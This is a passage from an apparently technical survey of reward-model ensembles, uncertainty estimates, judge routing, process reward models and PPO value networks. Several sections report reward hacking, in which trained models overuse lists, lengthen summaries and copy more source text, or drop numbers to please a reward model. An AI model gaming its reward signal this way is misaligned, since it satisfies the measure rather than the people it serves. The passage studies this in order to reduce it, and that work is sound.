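Coste and colleagues also trained the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but didn't stop it. Adding one with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping over-optimization required a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

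These figures cast doubt on Hahami and colleagues' proposed default of setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty. With a weight of 0.01, λ would be 50, whereas a λ of 0.5 worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The pretraining seed also changed which texts the model was trained on during pretraining. They added a small penalty to keep each reward model's scores centred near zero, because arbitrary offsets between models would make the minimum or median of their scores meaningless.

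The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, but they differed much more when used to choose the best of many answers. Out of 16 summaries, two of the largest models gave the same one the highest score 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they didn't.

The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than an ordinary answer from the starting model. Both ensembles have five members and use the mean.

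| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Pretraining each member separately makes some of the errors inherited from pretraining differ between members, so averaging can reduce them. However, an ensemble of five then requires five pretraining runs.

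In this study, the mean usually did as well as the cautious rules or better. On summaries, the minimum scored 88.3% and the mean scored 90.0%. Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 answers instead of 64 and used noisier labels, which may be why the cautious rules helped more in their tests.

The limits of ensembles were clearer in reinforcement learning, where they reduced the drop in score caused by a weaker KL penalty but didn't prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarizer against the smallest reward models and lowered the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01. The average score given by the larger reward model fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with an ensemble built from different fine-tuning seeds, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with one built from different pretraining seeds.

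Some forms of reward hacking affected every member:

- The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

None of the combination rules can correct an error that all the members share. If every member scores lists 3 points too high, the mean and the minimum both rise by 3 and the variance stays the same. In the training data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and all the members extended that preference to lengths far beyond the examples. Using different pretraining seeds doesn't add examples of those lengths to the training data.

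The larger reward model may have missed some reward hacking because it was trained on the same preference data. PaLM 2, a separate language model used as a second judge, found more reward hacking.

### Cheaper ensembles

Few developers can pretrain a large model five times, so most ensembles vary only small parts added to one pretrained network. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four cheaper ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty:

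- an ensemble of small output networks on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights spread through the language model
- one network run several times with different units switched off
- a single linear output layer with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty.

The main score rewarded confident correct comparisons and penalized confident wrong ones. The single Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of output networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Designs with a frozen network did much better when that network had already learned to score answers, which makes sense because a small output network can use only the information the frozen network provides.

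*RewardUQ* didn't train language models against these scores, so it can't show which method best resists reward hacking. It also warns that many systems don't centre the scores, which can make disagreement look much larger than it is.

### Sending doubtful comparisons to a judge

Researchers can also use a reward model's uncertainty to decide when to consult a second model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it judges. In one benchmark, using DeepSeek-R1 for every comparison took about ten times as long as using the preference model alone.

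The uncertainty in this system comes from a single model, not an ensemble. The preference model reads two answers together and predicts the difference between their rewards. It also computes

u = √( 1 + λ φᵀΣφ ),

where φ is a list of features of the comparison, λ is a scaling factor and Σ is smaller in directions with more training data. The term φᵀΣφ has the same form as the square of the exploration bonus for linear Q-functions. For familiar comparisons u is close to 1, and when it exceeds a threshold, the system asks the judge.

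Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to the judge. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

| Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The judge took longer on the uncertain comparisons, which suggests that they were harder. Routing by uncertainty was still more accurate for the same running time, reaching 90.6% in about 540 seconds compared with 89.1% for random routing. On RM-Bench, a harder test, using uncertainty to send 44% of comparisons to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random routing.

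The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. The trained model won 29.8% of the time on a benchmark of difficult prompts when the system sent about 18% of comparisons to the judge, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% without a judge.

The study used a single model partly because it needs only one run per comparison, and partly because ordinary reward scores have arbitrary offsets that make their variance across an ensemble ambiguous. These offsets cancel if disagreement is measured on the difference between two answers' scores, so an ensemble could also supply the routing signal, but the study didn't test one.

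### Step-level reward models and value networks

A process reward model scores each step of a solution by estimating the probability that the final answer will be correct. To create a training label for a step, researchers have a language model continue the solution from there several times. If 12 of 16 continuations reach the right answer, the label is 0.75. A process reward model is therefore a value function, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Its estimates depend on which language model finishes the solution.

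*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to split a process reward model's error into two parts. Suppose the reward model gives a step 0.80, the strong language model that produced the labels would succeed from that step 75% of the time, and the weaker one now in use would succeed 40% of the time. The total error is 0.40, of which 0.05 comes from imperfect learning and 0.35 from the change of language model.

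Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, trains an ensemble and a second network that estimates which members are most reliable for a given step. It then multiplies each member's weight by e^(−score/β), which shifts weight towards low scores as the adversary does in Hahami and colleagues' formula. If three equally reliable members give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and β is 0.5, the combined estimate falls from 0.67 to 0.58. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate estimates and better choices between solutions to problems that combine text and images.

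The ensemble's estimate shifts towards low scores only when its members disagree. If all of them learned the strong model's success rate and give 0.75, the estimate stays at 0.75 for any β, even though the weaker model succeeds only 40% of the time. Correcting that error requires some results from the weaker model.

Here too, one alternative to an ensemble is a model that predicts a distribution for the success probability instead of a single number, as in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026). With one of the four language models tested, this improved best-of-n selection by an average of 3.37 percentage points.

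Shared pretraining is a bigger problem for ensembles of value networks than for ensembles of reward models. PPO uses a value network to estimate the expected reward at each point in an answer, which helps identify the words that did better than expected. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained two small value networks from the same pretrained checkpoint on the same data (*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2025). The networks behaved almost identically, and averaging them helped little.

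Their remedy was to train each value network on a different half of the several answers that the language model writes to each prompt. Both networks see every prompt but learn from different outcomes. Their estimates then differed clearly, and the average guided training better. The full method improved on ordinary PPO by more than 6% for a language model with 4 billion parameters and by about 3% for models with 8 and 14 billion. Splitting the data helped because the networks' starting weights had almost no random differences, which are the usual source of variety in an ensemble.

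The full method also skips the points in an answer where the value networks agree most, on the assumption that little is left to learn there. In a test that reused each batch of data several times, skipping the 20% of points with the lowest disagreement raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. With only two networks, some of that agreement must be due to chance, and some may come from shared errors.

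Value networks can share errors, because a network can fail to distinguish between points in an answer. *Hista and Numca* (2026) found that the estimates of PPO's value network drifted towards the average reward of all answers to the same prompt. If two networks both did this, their estimates would agree closely but give no guidance about individual steps.

According to *DVPO* (2025), taking the minimum over several value estimates makes training steadier when rewards are noisy, but it also discards the high estimates that point to promising answers, and the trained language model generalizes less well.
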